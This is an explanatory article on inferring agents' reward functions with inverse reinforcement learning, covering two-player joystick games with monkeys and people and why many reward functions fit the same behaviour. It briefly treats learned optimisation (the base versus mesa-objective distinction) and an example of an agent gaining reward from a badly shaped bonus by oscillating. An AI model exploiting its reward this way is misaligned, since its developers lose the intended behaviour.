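# Inferring the Objectives of Learned Agents from Continuous Two-Player Behaviour with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

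## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does a second player change?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent, such as a person, animal, robot or piece of software, is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. IRL infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and models the agent as seeking a high total. Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Most of the theory concerns a single agent in a fixed environment. Two players who move continuously and react to each other, such as two people with joysticks or two trained programs, are harder to analyse because neither player's movements make sense without the other's.

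### From reward to behaviour, and back

In a simple example, a player uses a joystick to steer a dot on a screen around a barrier to a target. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the dot's position. The action is what the player does with the joystick at that moment. A policy is the player's rule, often probabilistic, for picking an action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt. The reward in this example is 1 when the dot touches the target and 0 at every other moment.

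Most models also include a discount factor, γ, which shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Suppose γ is 0.9, the route above the barrier takes five steps and the route below takes ten. Going above is then worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and going below is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35. These numbers are examples of Q(s,a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The value of the state, V(s), is the same expectation before the agent has chosen an action.

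Reinforcement learning and optimal control both solve the forward problem, which is to find a policy that earns a high total reward under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from the policy or from a finite set of trajectories. The observer usually also knows how the environment responds to each action.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the main reason to infer an agent's reward even when its policy is already known. Any reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour is enough to imitate it in its current environment, but predicting what it will do after the environment changes requires the specific reward it faces. That reward is hard to identify because many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

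### How the agent is assumed to choose

An observer can infer reward from behaviour only by assuming something about how the agent turns reward into action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model; a plainer name is "choice model". The simplest choice model is exact optimality, in which the agent only takes actions with the highest Q. It is also brittle, because it doesn't allow for mistakes. If the player steers below the barrier even once in fifty attempts, the observer has to conclude that the two routes are equally good.

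The usual alternative is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ):

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ), with the sum running over all the actions a′ available in s.

The player might choose any action, but is more likely to choose better ones. The smaller λ is, the more differences in Q affect the choice. With the two routes worth 0.59 and 0.35, a player with λ = 0.1 goes above the barrier about 92% of the time, and one with λ = 1 only 56%. As λ approaches zero, the rule approaches exact optimality. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that the rule is useful in practice because it can explain a poor action as a random mistake, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under it.

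To infer the player's objective, an observer runs the rule backwards. The difference between two actions' Q values equals λ times the logarithm of the odds between them. An observer who sees the player go above in 92% of cases and assumes λ is 0.1 infers a difference of 0.24, which is correct. An observer who assumes λ is 1 infers 2.4 from the same record. The inferred difference therefore depends heavily on the choice model, and the data alone will not correct a wrong λ here.

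Two versions of the softmax rule compute Q under different assumptions about the agent's future behaviour. The first assumes the agent will act optimally after the current choice, even though that choice may be a mistake. In the second, the agent maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how random its choices are. The value of a state is then λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is higher where the agent has more good options.

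*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Softmax on the optimal Q splits the traffic evenly at the first fork, so the separate road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. In the entropy version, the shared stretch gets twice as much traffic as the separate road because it leads to two good roads, so each road gets a third. Two analysts who both call their model "softmax" can therefore infer different rewards from the same trips.

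### Where the idea came from

In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem for control theory, which is to find the cost functions for which a given control law is optimal. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep the total low. In a simple example, a player uses a joystick to hold a dot on a centre line. The joystick sets the dot's velocity u, and cost builds up at the rate qx² + ru², where x is the dot's distance from the line, q is the weight on being off the line, and r is the weight on effort. Standard control theory gives the optimal rule as u = −kx, with the gain k equal to √(q/r). An observer who measures a gain of 3 can infer that q is nine times r, but can't infer either value, because doubling both weights leaves the player's behaviour unchanged.

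Cao and colleagues trace the question through 1970s economics, where researchers tried to recover utilities from people's choices, to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who raised it for machine learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for picking one. They assumed that the observed policy was exactly optimal, and they identified "degeneracy", the large number of reward functions that fit the policy, as a key issue. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that favours the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

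Maximum-entropy IRL replaced the assumption that agents act perfectly with a model of noisy behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues made a path's probability grow exponentially with its total reward and fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, and a softmax over optimal Q-values gave 77.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only a little came from using maximum-entropy IRL instead of the softmax over Q-values.

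Researchers have since applied the framework to language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The reward is missing, so developers have to learn it from human data.

### Adding a second player

A second player now uses a bar to guard a goal at the right edge of the screen. In the simplest version, each player chooses top or bottom once. The dot-player earns 2 for getting past at the top, 1 for getting past at the bottom and nothing if blocked. The bar-player earns 1 for a block.

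Suppose the bar-player guards the top 80% of the time. Aiming for the top is then worth 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the dot-player, and aiming for the bottom is worth 0.8. If the bar-player guards the top only 50% of the time, the values become 1.0 and 0.5, so the top is now the better choice even though the dot-player's reward function has not changed. With a second player, each player's environment includes the other's policy, and each player's Q is an average over what the other might do. A policy is therefore optimal only relative to a specified policy for the other player.

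Game theory has three replacements for it. A best response is a policy that earns a player the most reward against a given policy of the other player. If the bar-player guards the top 80% of the time, the dot-player's best response is always to aim for the bottom. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. In this game, the bar-player guards the top two-thirds of the time and the dot-player aims there half the time. The dot-player's reward is doubled at the top, but the doubling affects only the bar-player's equilibrium policy. Real players come close to an equilibrium at best, so researchers also use an approximate version. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) defines a player's regret as the most it could gain by switching policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. A pair of policies is an ε-Nash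 equilibrium when neither player's regret exceeds ε.

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the softmax rule, choosing better actions more often but not always, and evaluates those actions against an opponent who is noisy in the same way. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined it as a fixed point, a set of noisy policies in which each is the softmax response to the others. With λ = 0.5 for both players, the dot-player aims for the top about 60% of the time and the bar-player guards it about 60% of the time. The double payoff now draws the dot-player upwards, as intuition suggests. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, in the softmax version, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero.

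With two players, an inferred reward has to make each player's behaviour a sensible response to the other's. The players can still be handled separately. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues reduce an N-player game to N single-agent problems, but they found that naively learned rewards produced undesirable behaviour against players not in the training data.

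### Continuous movement and differential games

The choice between top and bottom greatly simplifies a joystick game, in which positions can take any value on the screen, a control can be any push of the stick, and both players adjust all the time. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) extends the softmax equilibrium to continuous states and actions. The sum in the softmax formula becomes an integral, and the chance that a player makes a given push falls exponentially with that push's expected cost, averaged over the other players' pushes. The players act independently at each instant, but each player's policy depends on the others' policies.

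Mehr and colleagues divide time into steps, whereas time in a differential game is continuous. The state changes at a rate that depends on every player's current control, and each player tries to minimise a cost that accumulates over time. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) studies a form that engineers favour because the mathematics stays tractable. The rate of change is linear in the state and the controls, apart from random noise, and the costs are quadratic. Each player follows a feedback strategy, meaning its control is a fixed multiple of the current state.

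For a small noise-free example, let x be the gap between the bar and the dot, and let the bar-player's cost build up at the rate qx² + ru², with q nine times r. While the dot stays still, this is Kalman's problem again, and the bar-player does best by closing in at a speed of three times the gap. Now let the dot-player flee at four times the gap. With the same cost function, the bar-player's best response is to chase at nine times the gap. An observer who overlooked the fleeing dot and applied the single-player formula would conclude that q is 81 times r. An observer who accounted for the dot-player's policy would recover the correct ratio of nine.

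In this example, the dot-player's policy was given. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, that policy must also be a best response to the bar-player's chase, so neither strategy can be worked out before the other. The equilibrium conditions are therefore coupled equations, one for each player. If the game ends at a fixed time, as a timed trial does, the strategies also change as the end approaches. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) treats this case.

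Joystick recordings always consist of samples taken at short intervals, so a researcher can treat the same recording as a differential game, which runs in continuous time, or as a discrete-time game with many small steps. Günther and colleagues note that most multi-agent IRL methods use discrete time, while the continuous-time methods developed from control theory.

### Three meanings of "objective"

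When the player is a trained program, "objective" can mean three different things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives each one its own name.

The training reward is the signal that developers used to train the agent. For a neural network that has learned to steer the dot, it is the line of code that returns 1 when the dot touches the target. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base objective.

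A rationalising reward is any reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, or as close to optimal as the choice model assumes. It corresponds to the behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define as the objective that perfect IRL would recover. They concede that arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, because its behaviour is optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

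A pursued goal is an outcome that the agent represents internally and acts to bring about. The similar term "mesa-objective" is somewhat narrower because it applies only to a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an internally represented objective. Whether a system does this depends on its internal workings, not its inputs and outputs. A network that steers the dot using learned reflexes may have no pursued goal, but IRL will still return a reward function for it. IRL always returns a rationalising reward, and we need further evidence to connect that reward to the training signal or to anything the agent pursues.

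## What was recovered from monkeys and people playing a penalty-shot game?

The dot-and-bar game is a simplified version of an experiment at Duke University in which pairs of rhesus macaques played a video game for juice. Iqbal and Pearson (2017), in *A Goal-Based Movement Model for Continuous Multi-Agent Tasks*, analysed about 7,000 rounds and described their method as inverse reinforcement learning. Iqbal, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Latent goal models for dynamic strategic interaction*, extended the analysis to 120 sessions and 59,884 trials. In both papers, the researchers inferred where on the screen each monkey was trying to go at each moment. These inferred positions are not a reward function, although one part of the model is called a "value function".

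### The game

The two monkeys sat at right angles to each other, each with a joystick and a monitor showing the same picture. The shooter steered a puck, which started at the left of the screen and could move in any direction. The goalie moved a bar up and down near the right edge. The shooter got a drop of juice if the puck reached the goal line behind the bar, and the goalie got one if the puck hit the bar. A trial also ended if the shooter let ten seconds pass without moving. The monkeys kept their roles for a whole session. Between blocks of roughly 200 trials, the experimenter adjusted the speeds of the puck and the bar so that each side won about half the time.

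The researchers knew the task's reward function because they had set it themselves: a drop of juice for winning and nothing for losing. They did not try to infer it from the movements. (Whether the monkeys also cared about something else, such as saving effort, is a separate question.)

Three monkeys played as shooter, and a fourth played only as goalie. About 60 times a second, the computer recorded the puck's horizontal and vertical position and the bar's vertical position. Iqbal and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to range from −1 to 1. The statistics usually used for simple choice games revealed little. The result of one trial depended significantly on the result of the previous trial in only 4 of the 120 sessions, and the shooters' paths varied widely.

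### From joystick to goal

In the talk slides *Systems neuroscience beyond the tuning curve*, Pearson says the model should strip out the joystick's limits and the details of the movement, but keep the player's hidden cognitive state and the interaction between the players. To do this, the model treats each movement as the last step in a chain that begins with a goal, the point on the screen that the player wants to reach at that instant.

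A controller turns the goal into a desired movement. It is a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, the kind of feedback rule that keeps a car at its cruising speed. It takes the error, which is the goal g minus the current position y, and responds to its present size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. If it responds to present size alone, the rule is

u = k(g − y),

where u is the desired control and k, the gain, sets how hard the player pushes for a given error. Each player has a separate controller for each direction of movement, and the model adds a little random noise to the output.

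The desired control, u, can be any number, but a joystick has a limited range. The model therefore sets the joystick position to tanh(u), an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The avatar then moves by its maximum speed times the joystick position.

What remains is a rule for how the goals themselves move, and this is where the opponent comes in. The probability of a sequence of goals depends on two terms, added up over time:

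log p(goals) = Σ [ V(g_t, s_t) − (g_t − g_{t−1})² / 2σ² ] + constant.

Here s is the state, made up of both players' positions and velocities. The squared term penalises sudden jumps from one goal to the next, and σ controls how strict the penalty is. V(g,s) is higher for places that tend to attract the player's goal in that state. It is a different quantity from the expected reward V(s), although they share a letter.

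Iqbal and colleagues made e^V a mixture of 20 Gaussians in every state, like 20 hills on the screen, so that they could draw samples from it. A neural network takes the state and outputs each hill's centre, width and weight. To generate the next goal, the model picks a hill at random according to the weights, then draws a point between the old goal and the hill's centre. With the old goal at 0 and the centre at 0.8, the new goal lands at 0.4 on average if the hill and the old goal pull equally, and at 0.6 if the hill pulls three times as strongly. When a shooter might go above or below the bar, the model can put a hill in each place, whereas a single hill would have to cover both and might be centred on the bar.

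Nobody can observe the goals, so the researchers used a second set of neural networks to estimate them from the recorded positions. They trained both sets together using variational inference, which maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data because the probability itself is too hard to compute.

### How well the model reproduced play

For most of their demonstrations, Iqbal and colleagues used 8,659 trials from the last ten sessions, all with the same shooter, holding back 15% for testing. On a held-out trial, the model's one-step-ahead predictions of the joystick signal stayed close to the real signal. Iqbal and colleagues caution that this reflects the accuracy of the networks that infer goals from the recording, and not necessarily that of the rule for how goals arise. The caution matters because a joystick record is easy to convert into a series of goals and back.

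As a harder test, the researchers had the model generate new play. They plotted 500 of its puck paths beside 500 real ones, and the two sets looked alike, with a similar variety of routes. They then tried two simpler models, one with a single hill instead of 20 and one with a linear function instead of the neural network. The full model predicted the joystick signal more accurately than either, generated more realistic paths and gave more varied completions when it took over a real trial partway through, though much of this comparison was by eye.

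Iqbal and Pearson compared the model with two more general neural networks. One, a deep latent Gaussian model, kept the goals and the controller but replaced the hills. The other, a variational recurrent network, predicted positions directly, without goals. Both produced varied paths early in training and then collapsed to a few types, which Iqbal and Pearson attributed to the points where play splits into several distinct routes. Because the network with goals but no hills also collapsed, the hills seem to be much of the reason the original model did not. Neither paper tested a model with hills but no goals, which would have shown whether the goals added anything beyond a direct model of the joystick.

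More direct evidence for the inferred goals comes from how well they predict where the puck will end up. At each moment of a trial, Iqbal and colleagues used linear regression to predict the puck's final height from the shooter's inferred goal, the puck's velocity, or where the shooter was looking. The goal became a better predictor than velocity within the first half-second and remained the best of the three until the last 0.3 seconds, when gaze became better. The full game state, with both players' positions and velocities, predicted better than any of them. Adding the goal to the state improved the prediction further, which the researchers took as a sign that goals contain information about intentions that the state does not.

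That may be too generous. Under purely proportional control, the goal is y + u/k, where u is a nonlinear rescaling of the puck's velocity. Adding the goal to the regression therefore supplies a nonlinear function of position and velocity, which a linear regression could not otherwise use. The controller's other two terms also make the goal depend on some recent history. The result shows that inferred goals are a useful summary of the movements, but a summary of the puck's recent path without inferred goals might have done just as well.

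The researchers also used the model as a simulator. They stopped a real trial midway, set the goalie's goal to the bottom of the screen for one step, and let the model play out the rest 200 times, then repeated this with the goalie's goal at the top. The simulated shooter went up when the goalie headed down, and vice versa. Extreme early moves tended to lose because the simulated goalie had time to reverse, while more ambiguous paths won more often. In similar simulations, Iqbal and Pearson found that the puck changed course earlier when the goalie's first goal was on the correct side. These experiments on a model of the monkeys show that the model had learned a two-way interaction instead of memorising paths, but they cannot show that a real monkey had a goal in the model's sense.

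Iqbal and colleagues also studied strategy without inferring the players' objectives, by counting how often each player reversed the joystick's direction and comparing sessions. Each additional reversal by the shooter was associated with a win rate about 4.8 percentage points higher. For goalies, the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent about whether reversals helped.

### The same movements, different goals

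While fitting the model, the researchers ran into two ambiguities, both small cases of the general problem that many objectives fit the same behaviour. The first is between the controller's gain, k, and the distance from the puck to the goal. Suppose the puck is at y = 0, the controller is purely proportional, and the monkey's desired control is u = 0.2. The goal is then at 0.2 if k = 1 and at 0.4 if k = 0.5, so a vigorous player with a nearby goal and a sluggish player with a distant one push the stick in exactly the same way. This holds at every moment, so doubling every distance between puck and goal while halving the gain reproduces the same trial.

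The full PID controller allows even more freedom. Iqbal and colleagues point out that, for any sequence of controls and any controller settings, one can generally solve for a sequence of goals that would have produced those controls.

The inferred direction of the goal depends only partly on the gain. Under proportional control, a monkey that pushes up has a goal somewhere above the puck, whatever the gain. But the horizontal and vertical gains are separate, so the angle can change. If both gains are 1, a push of 0.2 to the right and 0.2 upwards implies a goal at 45 degrees. If the horizontal gain is 0.5 and the vertical gain is still 1, the implied goal is 0.4 to the right and 0.2 up, at about 27 degrees.

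The second ambiguity comes from the limits of the joystick. To recover u, the analyst must invert tanh, which is almost flat near its ends. A joystick position of 0.99 corresponds to a desired control of 2.65, and a position of 0.999 corresponds to 3.80. With k = 1 and the puck at the centre, this difference of 0.009 in stick position shifts the inferred goal by more than half the width of the screen. Both inferred goals are also far beyond the screen's edge at 1. Near the middle of the stick's range, the same movement, from 0.100 to 0.109, shifts the inferred goal by only 0.009. When a monkey holds the stick against its stop, the analyst can infer only that the goal is at least a certain distance away.

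Iqbal and colleagues fixed the gain at k = 1, with no integral or derivative term, for the first 30 passes through the training data, then let all the controller's settings vary for 500 more. By then the networks had adapted to goals computed with k = 1, so the later training started from those goals. The researchers justify the choice by their idea of a goal as a point towards which the player wants to move. This is a sensible convention, but k = 0.5 fits the idea equally well and would have started the training from goals twice as far from the puck. The model's bias towards smooth goals also weakly favours a larger gain, for reasons that have little to do with monkeys. The goal is y + u/k, so a larger gain tends to make the goals jump less when the stick moves.

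To account for the joystick's limits, they added a penalty that grows once the centre of a hill lies more than 50% outside the game area. Without it, the goals went far off the screen, and half a second into an example trial both players' hills were well outside the game area. Iqbal and Pearson had used a similar penalty in the first version, and called the problem "nonidentifiability in the goal states". Using the penalty means assuming that monkeys aim at places they can see, or nearly see. It probably affects the gain as well. A desired control of 2.65 puts the goal at 2.65 if k = 1, but at 1.5 if k is about 1.8, so penalising distant goals favours a stronger controller.

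The researchers chose both assumptions, which may well be right, but different assumptions would have given a different map of the monkeys' goals from the same recordings. Iqbal and colleagues suggest a better way to handle the second problem, which they left to future work. They would treat a joystick reading near the limit as a censored measurement, one that gives only a minimum.

A newer experiment avoids the first problem by putting the possible goals on the screen. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of compositional control*, had 50 healthy volunteers and 19 epilepsy patients use a joystick to chase fleeing prey worth different numbers of points. If the prey is at 0.4, the player is at 0 and the desired control is 0.2, a proportional controller must have a gain of 0.5. The researchers did not know how a player chasing two prey divided the effort between them, so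 they estimated this weight together with the gains.

They then checked the method on simulated players whose settings they knew. The recovered weights had an average correlation of 0.57 with the true ones. For the controller that best fitted the real participants, which responds to both position and velocity, the recovered gains had a correlation of 0.67 with the true ones. A large gain could in principle compensate for a small weight, but the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.008. The type of controller was harder to identify. When the simulated player used the position-and-velocity controller, the analysis identified it only 43% of the time. Chericoni and colleagues therefore warn that the best-fitting controller need not be the one that people use. The method must also assume that players are chasing the prey, so it cannot discover a goal that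 the experimenters did not think of.

### Why V is not a reward

Iqbal and colleagues describe V as "more closely related to policy than expected value", although it resembles a reward in that it is a number and the player's goals tend towards places where it is high. The weights of the 20 hills always add up to 1, so V divides the same total among the possible goals in every state. It can therefore rank goals within a state, but it cannot express that one state is better for the player than another. For example, V cannot represent the difference between a shooter whose puck has an open line to the goal, who can expect almost a full drop of juice, and one whose puck is about to hit the bar, who can expect almost none.

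The model also has no reward-seeking step. Its neural network maps the state directly to the next goal without computing anything like Q, so nothing depends on what the player would gain later in the trial. Iqbal and Pearson describe the strategies that the monkeys adopted, but do not test whether these were optimal or model what either monkey believed about the other. They claim only that their assumptions are sufficient as an "as if" explanation, meaning that the monkeys moved as if they had goals that evolved in this way.

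The difference would matter as soon as the game changed. If the experimenters doubled the length of the bar, the rule for earning juice would stay the same, and an analyst could use it to calculate a new best response for the new layout. V would still draw the puck towards gaps that no longer existed. Iqbal and colleagues doubt that the model would extrapolate even within the original game. They suspect that a model trained without the trials in which the puck first moved upwards could not predict those trials. In the terms used here, they recovered a detailed policy, split into a part that sets goals and a part that moves the stick, with some freedom in how to divide the two.

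### People against people and programs

McDonald, Broderick and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian nonparametric models characterize instantaneous strategies in a competitive dynamic game*, adapted the game for 82 people, who played as the shooter in a brain scanner. The puck now moved rightwards at a constant speed, so the participant controlled only its vertical movement. Each trial lasted about 1.5 seconds. In half the trials the goalie was another person, and in the other half it was a program that followed the puck and then guessed a direction near the end. Participants and human goalies earned money for winning. Participants won between 43% and 76% of their trials.

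These players pushed the joystick close to its limit most of the time, so their paths were mostly straight lines joined by sharp turns. The monkey model has the most trouble locating a goal on paths like these. McDonald and colleagues left goals out of their model and treated each moment as a choice about whether to change direction. Each trial had about 95 such moments, and the player changed direction at about 4.6% of them.

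For each participant, the researchers estimated the probability of a change with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data without fixing its shape in advance and gives the uncertainty at each point. The inputs were the positions and vertical velocities of the puck and the bar, the time since the last change, the participant's experience against that opponent, and whether the opponent was the person or the program. The result is an estimate of the policy. Because the changes are visible in the recording, the researchers could estimate the policy directly from the data, without modelling a controller.

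The models fitted well, with a median area under the curve of 0.94 on held-out data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one moment when the player turned and one when the player did not, a model with this score gives the higher probability to the real turn 94% of the time. The score may be somewhat inflated because the researchers held out individual moments rather than whole trials, so most test moments had close neighbours in the training data.

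The participant's own velocity had the strongest influence on the decision to turn, followed by the time since the last turn and the puck's height. The goalie's position and velocity mattered less. McDonald and colleagues measured the goalie's influence by calculating how steeply the tendency to turn changed with small changes in the goalie's movements, allowing for uncertainty. By this measure, 71% of participants were more sensitive to the same opponent, of the two they faced, both early and late in the trial.

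A policy does not show how good a player's choices are, so the researchers fitted a separate model of value. It predicts whether the participant will win, given the current state, the opponent and the choice to turn or not. This is a version of Q with a reward of 1 for a win. They also estimated the value of a final move, which is the chance of winning if the player turns once more and then goes straight to the end. Better players were more likely to make their last turn when this value was high. Players whose timing was further from the best moment won less often, with correlations of −0.48 against each of the two human goalies and −0.30 against the program. The best and worst players had similar opportunities during a trial but differed in when they took them.

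McDonald and colleagues did not assume that anyone played optimally, because they estimated the policy and the value separately and then compared them. But they chose winning as the reward themselves and measured how well each choice served that goal. If a player turned too late, their model can show how much the delay reduced the chance of winning, but not whether the player misjudged the moment or simply enjoyed making one more feint. Inferring the player's objective would require distinguishing between those two explanations.

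*Neuronal mechanisms of dynamic strategic competition* (Jiang, McDonald and colleagues, 2023), a later study that varied the opponent more widely, compared 151 pairs of people with two pairs of monkeys in a similar game. Shooters of both species won more often when their final move was hard to predict, and they made most of their final moves within the period when a shot was most likely to succeed (78% for people and 60% for monkeys). Policy models like those in the earlier study scored between 0.66 and 0.73 for the monkeys, well below that study's median for people.

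The monkeys also played against a simple program, a recording of earlier play, and the recording while another monkey sat in the opponent's seat. In all three cases they won more and changed direction less often than against a live opponent. When two monkeys played each other from separate rooms, their play was indistinguishable from face-to-face play, so the difference depended on whether the opponent reacted, not on whether it was visible.

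The rule for winning was the same throughout, so a single reward function could in principle account for play against all of these opponents. It is less clear whether a single policy could. A monkey that turns in response to the bar will turn less often when the bar moves differently, even if its policy has not changed. To find out whether the policy had changed, Jiang and colleagues would have to compare the monkeys' choices in matching states against different opponents. McDonald and colleagues' model allows this comparison because it includes the opponent's identity as an input.

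## Why do many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

In the penalty-shot game, researchers had to estimate each monkey's policy from a limited number of trials. But even an observer who knew an agent's exact policy, its discount factor and how its environment responds to each action could not identify a single reward function. This problem is called non-identifiability, and the reward functions that fit the behaviour make up the feasible reward set. The problem arises even for a single agent in a fixed environment with a correct choice model. An opponent adds more ambiguity, and a wrong choice model adds error.

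### Rewards that fit a perfect agent

The simplest reward function that fits is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) exclude this answer in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action it never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take. Under this assumption, a player who always steers above the barrier can't have a reward of zero everywhere.

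Even so, many reward functions remain. One gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it follows its existing policy and 0 otherwise. Scaling all the rewards by the same positive factor also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, as in Kalman's problem.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger source of ambiguity, now called potential shaping. They were studying how to speed up an agent's training with extra rewards without changing which policy is best. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

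γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory that starts in s₀ and continues through s₁ and s₂, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do the terms for every later state. If the process continues indefinitely, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount.

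Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from scaling, any other change to the reward may alter which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced some well-known bugs in training to bonuses that did not have this form. For example, if an agent gets a bonus for every move towards the target and no matching penalty for moving away, it could gain reward by going back and forth.

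### The exact answer for softmax choice

A softmax agent's choices show how much better one action is than another, not just which action is best, as a perfect agent's do. This extra information rules out the zero reward, under which a softmax agent would choose uniformly at random. It also fixes the scale of the rewards if the observer knows λ. It does not rule out potential shaping, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible.

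Their theorem uses the entropy version of the softmax rule. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function f for which π is the agent's policy and v is its value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states.

Under the softmax rule, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Substituting for Q and solving for f gives the formula, with v in place of V. The harder part of the proof is showing that any v works. If f is built from an arbitrary v, the value function that solves the agent's problem is v, because γ is less than 1.

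Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state, which are the values of v.

The terms containing v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so every reward function in the feasible set is λ log π plus a shaping term. Skalse and colleagues showed that the other version, softmax on the optimal Q, leaves the reward ambiguous in the same way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as positions on a screen and pushes of a joystick. The observer can still recover the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that the agent has zero probability of reaching.

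### An example with two states

Suppose an agent is in one of two states, A or B, and can stay or switch at each step. In either state, it has an 80% chance of choosing the action that leads to B. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9.

If v is zero in both states, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. We call this the plain reward. Setting v(B) to 10 and v(A) to 0 gives a very different reward function, which we call the deposit reward.

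| Move | How often the agent chooses it | Plain reward | Deposit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from A to B | 80% | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Stay in A | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Stay in B | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Switch from B to A | 20% | −1.61 | 8.39 |

The deposit reward produces exactly the same behaviour as the plain reward. Under the deposit reward, the agent gets 9 less for entering B, 1 more for each step it stays there, and 10 more when it leaves. This works like a refundable deposit with interest. The agent discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so 10 at the next step is worth exactly 9 now, and the deposit leaves it no better or worse off.

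If γ is changed to 0, the agent cares only about its immediate reward. With the plain reward, it still switches from A to B 80% of the time. With the deposit reward, entering B brings an immediate loss and the agent places no value on the later refund, so it stays in A about 99.95% of the time. An observer could not have predicted which of these would happen from data collected at γ = 0.9, however much they had.

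### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity about the reward function as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

Predicting a softmax agent's behaviour in the same environment, finding the optimal policy there, and comparing any two policies from the same starting point all pass this test. For example, an agent that starts in A, enters B at once and stays there for ever earns a total of −2.2 with either the plain or the deposit reward, while an agent that stays in A for ever earns −16.1 with either. But the individual rewards are not a guide to what the agent likes, since the lowest number in the deposit reward belongs to a move that the agent usually makes.

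If the agent is perfectly optimal, the observer learns less. A player who always steers above the barrier shows that this route is better, but not whether the route below is slightly worse or disastrous. The observer can still compute an optimal policy for the same environment, provided the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. But Skalse and Abate proved that, in all but the most trivial environments, the observer can't reliably rank the other policies. This matters if someone uses the inferred reward to train a new agent, because training often stops short of the best policy. The observer also learns little about places the agent never goes, because the rewards there could take almost any values that wouldn't make a visit worthwhile.

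Predictions for a changed environment fail the test. Skalse and Abate proved that if γ changes at all, and the agent's actions have any effect on what happens next, the observed behaviour can't guarantee even the right optimal policy. In the two-state example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 reduces how often the agent chooses B from 80% to 78% if v(B) is 10, but to about 0.02% if v(B) is 1,000. The worst case therefore involves enormous rewards that almost cancel out, and a small change is much less of a problem for an observer who has good reason to rule these out.

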